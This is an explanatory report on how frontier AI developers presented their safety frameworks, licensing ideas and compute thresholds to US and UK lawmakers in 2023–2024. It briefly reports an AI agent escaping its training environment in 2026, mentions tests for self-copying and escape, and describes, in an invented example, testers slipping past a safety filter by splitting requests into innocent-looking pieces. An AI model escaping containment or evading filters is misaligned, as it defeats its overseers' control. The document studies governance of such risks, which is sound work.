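# How frontier AI developers presented their own safety frameworks to lawmakers, 2023–2024

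## What the safety frameworks are and how companies give evidence to lawmakers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Between September 2023 and May 2024, each published a safety framework, a company policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. During 2023 and 2024, their leaders also told legislators and regulators in the United States and Britain how the companies test and restrict their models, and offered those practices as a basis for law.

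At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested licensing and testing rules for powerful models. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large corporations coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023).

The offer left lawmakers with a problem, because the companies that a law would restrain were also supplying the model for it. The companies knew far more than Congress did about testing these systems, so it would have been foolish to ignore them. But a rule copied from a company's own policy may omit whatever the company found it convenient to leave out. Shaping rules to serve the companies they ought to restrain is usually called regulatory capture, and it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversaw its framework in the first year, told VentureBeat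 that when a company both releases models and tests them, "there is a temptation to make the tests too easy".

### Three frameworks with a common structure

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely modeled on the US biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens, and committed Anthropic to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures were inadequate for its models.

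OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which has a four-point scale, from low to critical, for a model's risk in cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The framework was partly a plan for future work, and *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) set early 2025 as the target for fully implementing it. All three companies have since revised their frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists Anthropic's as version 3.4 in *Published company policies*.

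The companies' frameworks use different terms but work in much the same way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes what the policies of twelve companies have in common. As an invented example, suppose a company called Northgate is training a model called Heron.

Safety frameworks cover only extreme harms. Anthropic's 2023 policy covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Other policies cover bias and misinformation. Northgate begins by naming a threat. Its security staff worry that Heron could help an amateur hacker shut down a city's water supply, and they list the stages at which an amateur would normally get stuck.

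Next, Northgate sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind (2024) looks for the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause the harm. One of its thresholds is the ability to let an amateur carry out a sophisticated and severe cyberattack, for instance on critical national infrastructure. Northgate borrows this idea and decides that Heron reaches the threshold if people with one college computing course can use it to seize a water utility's controls and could not have done so with a search engine. Northgate compares Heron with a search engine because a model that repeats what anyone can look up adds little danger.

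Northgate then tests Heron on a replica of a utility's network, using sixty volunteers with suitably modest training. Half of them get a search engine, and the other half get a search engine and a version of Heron without its usual refusals. Northgate removes the refusals because safety training can hide what a model is able to do. OpenAI likewise commits to testing versions that it has tuned for misuse. One volunteer in the search-engine group gains control of the pumps, compared with seven in the Heron group, which is above the alarm threshold of five that Northgate had set.

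The frameworks deliberately set their warning thresholds below the level of capability considered dangerous, because models improve between tests. How long a company can safely wait before testing again is a matter of judgment, and the three companies chose different intervals, so legislators had no single industry practice to copy into a statute. All three use effective compute, a measure of the computation that goes into training, adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's 2023 framework calls for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubles. Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in its 15 October revision, sets the trigger at a fourfold increase or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

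Heron has crossed the framework's threshold, so Northgate must apply the matching safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's controls. Others limit what ordinary users can get out of the model. Northgate moves the weights to highly secure servers, trains Heron to refuse help with attacks on utilities, and adds a filter to detect such requests. It also pays for red teaming, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. It then repeats the volunteer experiment on Heron with the safeguards in place and will accept at most two successes.

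Six volunteers succeed because the filter misses requests that they split into innocent-looking pieces. Northgate therefore has to hold Heron back past its launch date. The engineers spend two months on the filter, and Heron goes on sale only after a third run, in which two volunteers succeed.

The earlier steps matter because they can lead a company to hold a model back, but the wording of this commitment varies widely. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the company may release only models that score "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and may keep developing only those that score "high" or below. OpenAI could therefore keep training a "high" Heron but not release it. Google DeepMind left itself more options. If safeguards were not ready, it would pause deployment or development, or else "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. By METR's count in December 2025, all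 twelve companies described safeguards for deployment, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

In this story, Northgate chose the threat, the five and the two, ran the tests, and read the results. The real frameworks do involve other reviewers, though mostly on the company's terms. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Independent auditors check the evaluations as often as the advisory group decides, or when leadership or the board asks. Google DeepMind said only that it would explore how to involve independent third parties.

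### The channels of evidence

Companies put these practices before lawmakers in several ways, with different obligations attached.

Sworn testimony carries the heaviest legal consequences. The Senate Judiciary Committee customarily swears in its witnesses, and a witness who knowingly lies under oath on a material point risks prosecution for perjury. When Altman told the senators in May 2023 that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before release, he was making the kind of factual claim that an oath covers. An oath gives much less assurance about opinions on what Congress should do, and it does not make a company's plans enforceable. Witnesses usually file a longer written statement as well. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), a six-page statement from Anthropic's chief executive, is the source for most of what the company asked of the Senate that summer.

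After a hearing, senators send written questions. The company has weeks to reply with its lawyers' help, and no rule forbids vague answers. The questions and answers are published in the official record, which for OpenAI is the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. These answers can be more revealing than the hearing because the questions are narrower. Senator John Kennedy asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before deployment. Altman (2023) did not provide one in *Questions for the Record*. He wrote that OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets and at other times judged whether its understanding of the risks had settled enough.

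US agencies, by contrast, can publish questions about a policy they are considering and invite anyone to reply. The Commerce Department did this on AI accountability in 2023, and the companies commented in June. Nobody has to reply, and a company can skip questions it doesn't want to answer. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, but the comments consist mostly of recommendations, which are hard to prove false.

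In Britain, a select committee of the House of Lords issues a call for written evidence and then invites some witnesses to answer questions in public. Witnesses seldom take an oath, but Parliament can treat a deliberate attempt to mislead a committee as contempt. The committee then publishes a report, and the government by convention replies. The report's recommendations do not bind the government or the companies.

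A letter on a bill is the closest of these to bargaining, because the company is responding to a drafted text and can name the clauses it wants removed. The company does not write under oath or answer questions, and it has no obligation to legislators even if they make the changes. Anthropic sent such a letter in August 2024 to Gavin Newsom, California's governor, about SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of frontier models.

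Some important documents came by other routes. Before the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Anthropic described its safety policies for the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and OpenAI described its own in an update on its approach to frontier risk (OpenAI, 2023). That December, Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, gave a statement to the Senate AI Insight Forum, a series of closed meetings for senators (Mądry, 2023). In October 2024, Anthropic published a general case for narrowly targeted regulation, addressed to no particular committee.

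For most of 2023 there were no safety frameworks, so developers who testified before the first one appeared were not defending one.

| Date | Document | What it cites |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Altman's Senate testimony, transcript by Hendrix | Current practices only |
| June 2023 | Companies' comments to the US Commerce Department | Current practices only |
| 22 June 2023 | Altman's written answers to senators | Current practices only |
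| 25 July 2023 | Amodei's written Senate testimony | Current practices only, plus the White House voluntary commitments of that month |
| **19 September 2023** | **Responsible Scaling Policy** | **First publication** |
| Autumn 2023 | Anthropic's response to the UK government | Published framework |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI's update for the UK summit | Planned framework |
| 6 December 2023 | Mądry's statement to the Senate forum | Planned framework, twelve days before publication |
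| **18 December 2023** | **Preparedness Framework (Beta)** | **First publication** |
| **17 May 2024** | **Frontier Safety Framework** | **First publication** |
| August 2024 | Anthropic's letter to Governor Newsom on SB 1047 | Published frameworks |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's case for targeted regulation | Published framework |

The House of Lords inquiry on large language models has no single entry because it ran from 2023 into 2024, and the first two frameworks came out during that time. A company could cite only the frameworks that existed when it wrote its evidence.

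### The kinds of rule on offer

Lawmakers heard four main proposals for turning company practice into law. They can be combined, but they differ in who makes the decision about a model like Heron.

Under licensing, Northgate would need government permission before building or releasing Heron. Altman supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future models more capable than those already shown to be safe, and compared the idea to licences in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Licensing gives the final decision to someone with no stake in the launch date. However, a large company can meet the requirements more easily than a small rival can, so a licensing proposal from a market leader raises suspicion of regulatory capture. In his answers, Altman listed the burden on smaller firms as an open question, along with how to define the models that would need a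 licence.

A pre-release testing requirement is a legal duty to test a model before releasing it. In stronger versions, which Amodei wanted, the model must also pass. Whoever writes the standard, rather than Northgate, would then choose five or two. It is unclear whether anyone could have written a good standard in 2023. Amodei also told the Senate that the science of testing AI systems was in its infancy, far behind that for cars and airplanes, and asked for public money to develop it.

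With a publication duty, Northgate would have to publish its framework and test results, but it would not need an official's approval for Heron. California later enacted a duty of this sort in Senate Bill 53. In the text that METR reproduces, the bill requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Under a publication duty, the state does not need to know the right alarm level, which is an advantage when nobody knows it. But if the duty were only to publish, Northgate could legally set its alarm at fifteen volunteers instead of five, as long as it published that level and kept to it. This rule also requires the least of a company that already publishes its framework.

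Liability applies only after harm occurs, so nobody inspects Heron in advance. If an attacker uses it to cut off a city's water, the victims sue and a court decides who pays. At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted AI companies to be liable for harm they cause, and warned against repeating Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most claims over what their users post. Altman replied in writing that AI services, the businesses that build on them, and the users should share responsibility according to the choices each controls. On that principle, Northgate would blame the attacker and cite the two months it spent repairing the filter. Even if a court held Northgate entirely responsible, the victims could not collect more than the company had. Anthropic and OpenAI both count damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars as catastrophic, and very few companies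 could pay a judgment of that size.

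## May 2023: OpenAI asks the Senate for licensing

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He and several colleagues said that Congress had acted too late on social media and that they wanted to write rules for AI sooner. The other two witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the AI industry. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

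OpenAI had not yet published its Preparedness Framework, so Altman described only the company's current practices to the senators.

### The testing of GPT-4

Altman's main example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. OpenAI's evaluation before the release had included outside red teaming and dangerous-capability tests. Altman wrote in his statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), that GPT-4 refused more than 99 percent of requests for content that OpenAI's policies disallowed and was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer them.

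Those numbers measure how well OpenAI had trained the model to refuse requests, not what it could do without those refusals. Two other tests described in the statement came closer to measuring danger. Outside experts had probed GPT-4 for help with conventional and unconventional weapons, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, had run a preliminary test of the model's ability to act autonomously. Altman's statement did not include the result of the autonomy test.

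He also claimed more in speech than in writing. He told the senators that before releasing any new system, OpenAI engages outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits". In writing, he said that OpenAI engages them for feedback and was exploring further ways to get external validation. An audit normally checks something against a standard, and in May 2023 the industry had no agreed standard for dangerous capabilities.

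In his written answers of 22 June, Altman said that a safety board reviewed OpenAI models likely to have much greater and more novel capabilities than earlier ones, often because they were trained with far more computing power. Models technically comparable to those already on the market skipped the board, though they might still undergo some evaluations. OpenAI was already sorting its models by expected capability, and the licensing plan would have given a government agency a similar job.

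### The licence Altman described

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman said he would create an agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and can revoke the licence. He would also write safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Finally, he would require audits by independent experts, so that compliance did not rest on the word of the company or the agency alone.

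Kennedy asked Altman to send the list of tests, and Altman agreed. His June answers did not include the list, but he enclosed GPT-4's system card, OpenAI's published report on the model's risks.

Senator Lindsey Graham was most interested in the power to revoke licences. He compared AI to nuclear power, where a company needs a licence to build a plant, and asked whether an agency should be able to put a developer out of business. Altman said that should "clearly" be part of the agency's powers.

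Altman asked for less in his written statement than in his spoken testimony. He suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a crucial threshold of capabilities, with incentives for full compliance. Registration can mean only telling the government that a model exists. A senator who read only the statement could have concluded that OpenAI would be satisfied with registration alone.

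Neither version would probably have covered the models then on sale. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, Altman replied that he did not intend it for what current models could do. He had in mind systems approaching artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking.

He also told Senator Jon Ossoff that the law should not hold back smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. He said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computation used to train a model, though regulators would have to adjust it as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capability and, when pressed for examples, named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behavior and to help create novel biological agents. He told Senator Peter Welch that smaller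 models can also do great harm, so models below the threshold would still face some rules.

Whether the licensing threshold is based on compute or capability matters in practice because Altman wanted to license development as well as release. A company can estimate its training compute before it starts, but it can confirm a capability only by testing a model that is at least partly trained. Under a rule based only on capability, Northgate might not learn that it needed permission to train Heron until after it had done so.

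### An international inspectorate

Senator Dick Durbin pointed out that an American agency would have no authority over developers abroad. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, as a precedent. He thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to work with, given its power over the companies and the small supply of advanced chips.

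Six days after the hearing, Altman developed the idea in a post called *Governance of superintelligence*, written with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. They wrote that any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources would eventually need to answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They also suggested that developers might agree, with that authority's backing, to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year.

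The three wanted to let companies and open-source projects below the threshold continue without licences or audits. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, they warned that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would "water down the focus" on the systems that worried them.

### Why require permission in advance?

The case for licensing, which Altman and Marcus largely made between them, depends on several claims, some much better supported than others.

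The first is that a future model could cause severe harm. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," Altman told the senators. He did not suggest that GPT-4 could already cause such harm, but none of the witnesses or senators seriously disputed his forecast.

Licensing also assumes that punishing harm after it happens is not enough. Senator Josh Hawley thought punishment might be enough, and proposed a federal right for injured people to sue AI companies. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself, though it is much less so for a harm on the scale of a novel pathogen.

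Licensing also requires an examiner who can recognize a dangerous model before its release, and this was the weakest part of the case for it. In his June answers, Altman described standardized tests for dangerous capabilities as an active area of research. He had also argued in his statement that OpenAI could not anticipate every abuse or failure, and therefore had to release models gradually and learn from real use. A government examiner could not anticipate them all either. As a partial solution, Marcus suggested releasing a system to a million or ten million people before offering it to a hundred million. A licence could have worked in similar stages, but nobody at the hearing set out the details.

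Someone other than the developer also has to make the decision. Marcus said the big companies' preferred plan "boils down to 'Trust us'", and cited OpenAI as an example of how a company's mission can change. He said OpenAI had set out to be free of any need for financial return, but seven years later was largely beholden to Microsoft. Altman did not dispute the need for outside judges.

Finally, licensing works only if the government is capable of enforcing it. Altman expected only a small number of companies to have the resources to train leading models, and told Senator Cory Booker that this made them easier to watch. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, was less hopeful. He told the witnesses that unless Congress gave a new agency money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them".

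These claims were a good argument in 2023 for an agency that would hire experts and develop tests, but a weaker one for an agency that would immediately start refusing licences, because it would have had little reliable evidence to base refusals on.

### Capture, entry barriers and Brussels

BigDATAwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) reported that, outside the hearing, some people disdained the idea while other AI experts applauded it.

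Hawley objected that government agencies are usually captured by the industries they regulate. Marcus supported licensing but shared this worry. He feared rules that resembled "greenwashing", changing little but imposing such a burden that only large companies could comply.

Parts of Altman's testimony show how regulatory capture might have begun. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules, and Altman said he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked whether anyone else was qualified, and Altman offered to send recommendations. He also told Hawley that OpenAI wanted to build on the standards it had developed for GPT-4. None of this was improper, but an agency that hired the people OpenAI recommended and enforced tests based on the company's own would have found it hard to say no to OpenAI.

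OpenAI responded to concerns about entry barriers by proposing to require licences only for models above the threshold. Altman told Welch that regulation should focus on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that Congress should not impose burdens that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. The threshold would protect a start-up only until its models were good enough to compete with those of the leading companies. The start-up would then need a licence, which the incumbents would already have. But a company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably pay for compliance too, though waiting months for a licence might hurt it more than the fees.

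IBM opposed the agency. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and to rely on existing regulators. Hirono doubted that this would work for a general-purpose tool, since the same system can write a joke or help with election fraud. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research center, said Altman's proposals did not go far enough. She wanted limits on AI in policing and on the use of biometric data, and noted that Altman had shown no sign of slowing ChatGPT's development.

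OpenAI's conduct in Europe gave the critics more grounds for criticism. On 24 May, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act, but would stop operating there if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. In June, TIME magazine reported on documents it had obtained from the European Commission, which showed that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 to soften the bill. The bill would have placed strict legal duties on high-risk systems, and OpenAI had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves, but it did place some duties on their developers.

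OpenAI told TIME that European policymakers had asked for its views, that the bill had changed substantially since then, and that it supported the EU's safety goals. Its positions in Brussels and Washington were not strictly contradictory, since the heavy duties it resisted in Brussels applied to a model it was already selling, while those it supported in Washington were for models nobody had built yet. Still, a company that wanted credit for supporting regulation with little immediate burden would have done much the same.

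### OpenAI's position on prior approval after 2023

OpenAI repeated its support for licences in its June 2023 comment to the Commerce Department. In September, Blumenthal and Hawley included a licensing regime in their outline for an AI law, but Congress did not enact it.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race against China. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. When Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior government approval like the EU's, Altman said it would be "disastrous". TheWrap's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Pushes for More AI 'Freedom,' Less Regulation* reports that he also said he did not think the industry needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards for AI, though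 it could be helpful.

This looked like a reversal of Altman's support for licences. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, called it the final form of "Altman's pivot to jingoism". A more charitable reading is that Cruz was asking about a heavy European system, while the 2023 plan covered only the most capable models. But Altman's answer to Cruz made no exception for those models, though he had once wanted an agency for them that could shut a company down.

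By June 2026, President Trump had signed an executive order asking AI companies for 30 days' notice of powerful new models, Semafor reported. This is milder than licensing because notice gives officials time to prepare but does not by itself let them stop a release.

Altman resumed his calls for common rules in September 2026, when he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That month, OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment.

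On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said that passing each successive threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Their reasoning had shifted since 2023, when Altman's examples of danger were specific abilities such as making biological agents. They now argued, in a passage quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding.

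Their suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means roughly that the model is as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Altman and Brockman wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin pointed out that they did not say what the threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

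Suppose Heron reached one of these limits. Under the plan Altman gave Kennedy in 2023, Northgate would apply to a government agency, which could refuse permission and revoke the company's licence if it went ahead anyway. Under the 2026 proposal, Northgate would still have to demonstrate its safeguards, but Altman and Brockman named nobody with the authority to reject them. The obligation would come from an agreement among developers, which would not bind rivals that had not joined. The trigger would also differ, because a perplexity limit could stop Heron for its general capability even if Northgate had found no specific danger. The nearest precedent in OpenAI's proposals is the May 2023 cap on yearly growth, which an international authority was supposed to back.

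Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. As written, it does not bind anyone. Altman and Brockman argued that cautious labs would fall behind without shared rules, and they said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". A voluntary agreement does not solve that problem for any lab whose rivals refuse to sign. The licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023 could have solved it, at least among American companies.

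## June 2023: the companies' comments to the US Commerce Department on AI accountability

Four weeks after Altman's testimony, OpenAI repeated its case for licences in writing to the Commerce Department. Anthropic and Google also answered the department's request for comment, and the three companies gave quite different advice. They described their current practices and the rules they wanted. None cited a safety framework, because nobody had published one yet.

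### What the government asked

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, published its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) on 13 April. The request had 34 questions and a deadline of 12 June. It asked how people outside a company could get reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective, ethical and safe. It focused mainly on audits, assessments and certifications, and asked who should carry them out, at what point in a system's life, against which standards, and who should pay.

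Frontier models were a small part of NTIA's inquiry, which also covered software that screens job applicants, privacy, and discrimination. But NTIA also asked whether accountability practices can have a meaningful impact without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds, a question that applied directly to the policies the companies would soon publish.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research center at Utah State University, pointed out in its own comment that NTIA cannot impose binding rules, so the agency's eventual report would have only persuasive value. The companies could therefore support a strict rule in June 2023 knowing that it would not bind them unless another agency or Congress adopted it.

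According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the agency received roughly 1,447 comments in response to its request for comment (NTIA 2023), including about 1,250 from individuals and about 175 from institutions. Nearly half of the institutional comments came from businesses and trade associations.

### OpenAI: tests now, licences later

Much of OpenAI's six-page *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) describes what the company was already doing. OpenAI published system cards for new systems it deployed, and had so far produced two, for GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. It preferred to describe a whole system because the same model can do more or less harm depending on who has access to it, what the usage rules forbid and how closely the company watches for abuse.

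OpenAI's staff and outside testers it chose, mostly academics and industry professionals, also red teamed systems during development. Red teaming could reveal risks that nobody yet knew how to measure. OpenAI then built automated tests for some of these risks to compare successive versions of a model. The results helped it decide which version to deploy.

OpenAI's examples of these automated tests covered erotic content, hateful content and self-harm. Like the refusal rates in Altman's Senate statement, these tests gave little information about a model's capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it was still "exploring and building" dangerous-capability evaluations, ranging from simple automated checks to intensive examinations by human experts.

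OpenAI supported licences for future, more capable models, as Altman had in the Senate. Its comment said that developers might also have to register training runs expected to produce such models, and that licence holders might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art safeguards. Altman had wanted specific tests that a model must pass, but the comment included no pass mark, and assessing a risk is much easier than keeping it below a set level.

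One new idea came from OpenAI, which wrote that licensing computing providers could be a powerful extra tool for enforcement. It did not explain how, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips in large data centers, which are hard to hide. If Northgate rents its chips, the law could forbid the provider to start a run of Heron's size until Northgate shows its licence. The provider would have a reason to check, because it could lose its own licence. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and computing supplier, also favored licences for infrastructure providers, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*. The method would work less well on a developer that owned its data centers, because the company would be checking itself.

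OpenAI was less committal about outside audits. It wrote that independent assessments "may be increasingly valuable" as models improved, but listed several unresolved questions: how to choose assessors with the right expertise and incentives, what to assess a model or company against, and how to allow for a system that keeps changing. These difficulties are real. An auditor whom a company chooses and pays, for instance, has a reason to be lenient. But Altman had told Senator Kennedy in May that he would require independent audits, and in June OpenAI wrote that it was "monitoring and considering" its own approach to them.

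### Anthropic: disclosure, a register and outside testers

Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* is more than three times as long as OpenAI's and far more specific.

Anthropic had a low opinion of the tests then available, including its own. It wrote that many people outside AI labs wrongly assumed that precise tests existed for whatever policymakers cared about. One of its examples was BBQ, a set of questions used to check a model for social bias. Eight researchers had spent six months building it, and developers still had to write the software to run it. A good test for whether a model can deceive people or act on its own is presumably harder to build.

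Anthropic asked for public money for evaluation research. In the near term, it also wanted the law to require companies to disclose their evaluation methods and results, though not publicly where that would expose confidential information. In the longer term, it wanted agencies such as the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write evaluation standards for companies to follow.

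It also proposed a confidential register of large training runs. Before training began, a developer would tell its own government the model's size and type, the total computing power, the expected completion date, the people responsible and the safety plan, including how it would monitor and halt the run. The developer would not need permission, but officials would learn of a powerful model months before its launch. Anthropic also raised, as possibilities for governments to explore, tougher measures such as safety checks on large new models, on-site monitoring, a register of advanced chips, and enforcement against developers that broke the rules. Together these would come close to the licensing system that Altman had described.

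In the comment, Anthropic's heading for this proposal was "Require pre-registration for large AI training runs". *Charting a path to AI accountability*, the public summary on Anthropic's website, uses "Establish" instead, which is slightly milder because, unlike "Require", it could describe a voluntary scheme. The text under the two headings is almost the same, so the change may only have been an editor's preference.

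Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would also have to let outsiders red team it. NIST could run these tests, or researchers could run them through remote access to the model. Nearly everyone with the necessary skill worked for the AI labs, so Anthropic wanted good outside testers to be available before the law required outside testing.

Since November 2022, Anthropic had worked with the Alignment Research Center to test whether its models could survive and spread on their own. Anthropic concluded that auditors still depended heavily on the labs' staff, who knew best how to draw out what a model could do. It acknowledged this conflict of interest and suggested temporary exchanges of staff between auditors and companies. These exchanges would teach auditors a great deal but might also make them friendlier with the people they were supposed to check.

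Anthropic was firmer about access. It argued that auditors must be able to fine-tune a model themselves, because auditors with only ordinary customer access will miss abilities that appear after fine-tuning. It was building a way for the Alignment Research Center to fine-tune its models without access to the weights.

### A rule for halting deployment

Anthropic's strictest proposal was a rule for when developers must halt deployment of a model. More research would first have to establish a risk threshold, and the law could then require every model to be tested against it. A model below the threshold could go on sale once it was verified to meet existing safety standards. If a model was above the threshold, and the safety assessments and safeguards were insufficient, the developer would have to notify regulators, who could review it immediately, and halt deployment until the right safeguards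 had been determined.

If the government adopted Northgate's own alarm level of five successful volunteers as the threshold, Heron would exceed it with seven. That alone would not stop the launch, because safeguards might reduce the danger. But six volunteers still succeed against the first safeguards, and the limit is two, so Northgate would have to halt the launch and call the regulator. It could sell Heron once the better filter brought the number down to two.

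The launch date is the same as under Northgate's own policy. Anthropic's rule resembles a safety framework in its thresholds, tests, safeguards and power to halt, and Anthropic published such a framework three months later. Under the rule, a regulator also learns of the failed test. Under a purely private policy, Northgate could have kept the six successes to itself or decided that six was good enough.

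But Anthropic did not say who would decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. If Northgate decides, it can raise its limit from two to six and launch on schedule without notifying anyone. If the regulator decides, Northgate needs approval for every model above the threshold, which makes the rule a form of licensing. The rule applies only to deployment, so Northgate could keep training Heron in the meantime. The rule also could not take effect until someone had established the threshold, which nobody knew how to do in June 2023.

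### How much training reaches 10^26 FLOP?

In the meantime, Anthropic suggested that any training run of at least 10^26 FLOP could trigger a new round of audits and assessments, and called the same figure a plausible threshold for its register.

A common approximation helps to show how much training that is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, roughly, the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments that it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

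If Heron has a trillion parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so Northgate has to register the run. With 15 trillion tokens, it would not have to.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Reaches 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, released in 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | No |
| Smaller invented model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
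| Heron, shorter run | 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Heron, longer run | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

Heron crosses the line at about 16.7 trillion tokens. GPT-3 would have needed more than 300 times as much training compute to get there.

This was a high threshold in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October used the same figure as an initial threshold for reporting to the government. NTIA's report based on the comments, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), described the order's reporting requirement as covering certain models more capable than any yet released. Anthropic's register would therefore probably have included no models already on sale, including Anthropic's own.

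### What Anthropic did not want in law

Anthropic suggested the 10^26 cutoff for audits but argued a page later against relying on compute thresholds. It wrote that such thresholds change rapidly as the technology advances, and that rules based mainly on compute are likely to cover too much or too little. It wanted regulators to look at what a model can do, whatever its size. OpenAI was more open to using compute. It called the unusual scale of its own computing resources a promising basis for extra duties on companies like itself, though it gave no number.

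Anthropic's two positions are compatible up to a point. A register, like Altman's licence, has to apply before training starts, when the model's capabilities cannot yet be tested. Registering is also a fairly light burden, so it does not matter much if the compute cutoff includes a harmless model. Anthropic wanted the more burdensome decision, whether to halt a release, to depend on capability, and it described compute as a rough proxy and a stopgap.

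The cutoff is harder to defend for the models it misses. If Northgate chose the shorter run in the table, it would train Heron on a quarter fewer tokens and avoid both the register and the audit, though Heron might be nearly as capable. Better algorithms would let more capable models fall below the cutoff. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with an eighth of the compute. A model can also change without a big training run. Anthropic gave the example of a developer that adds or removes a classifier, a program that sorts content, and gets dramatically different test results without retraining.

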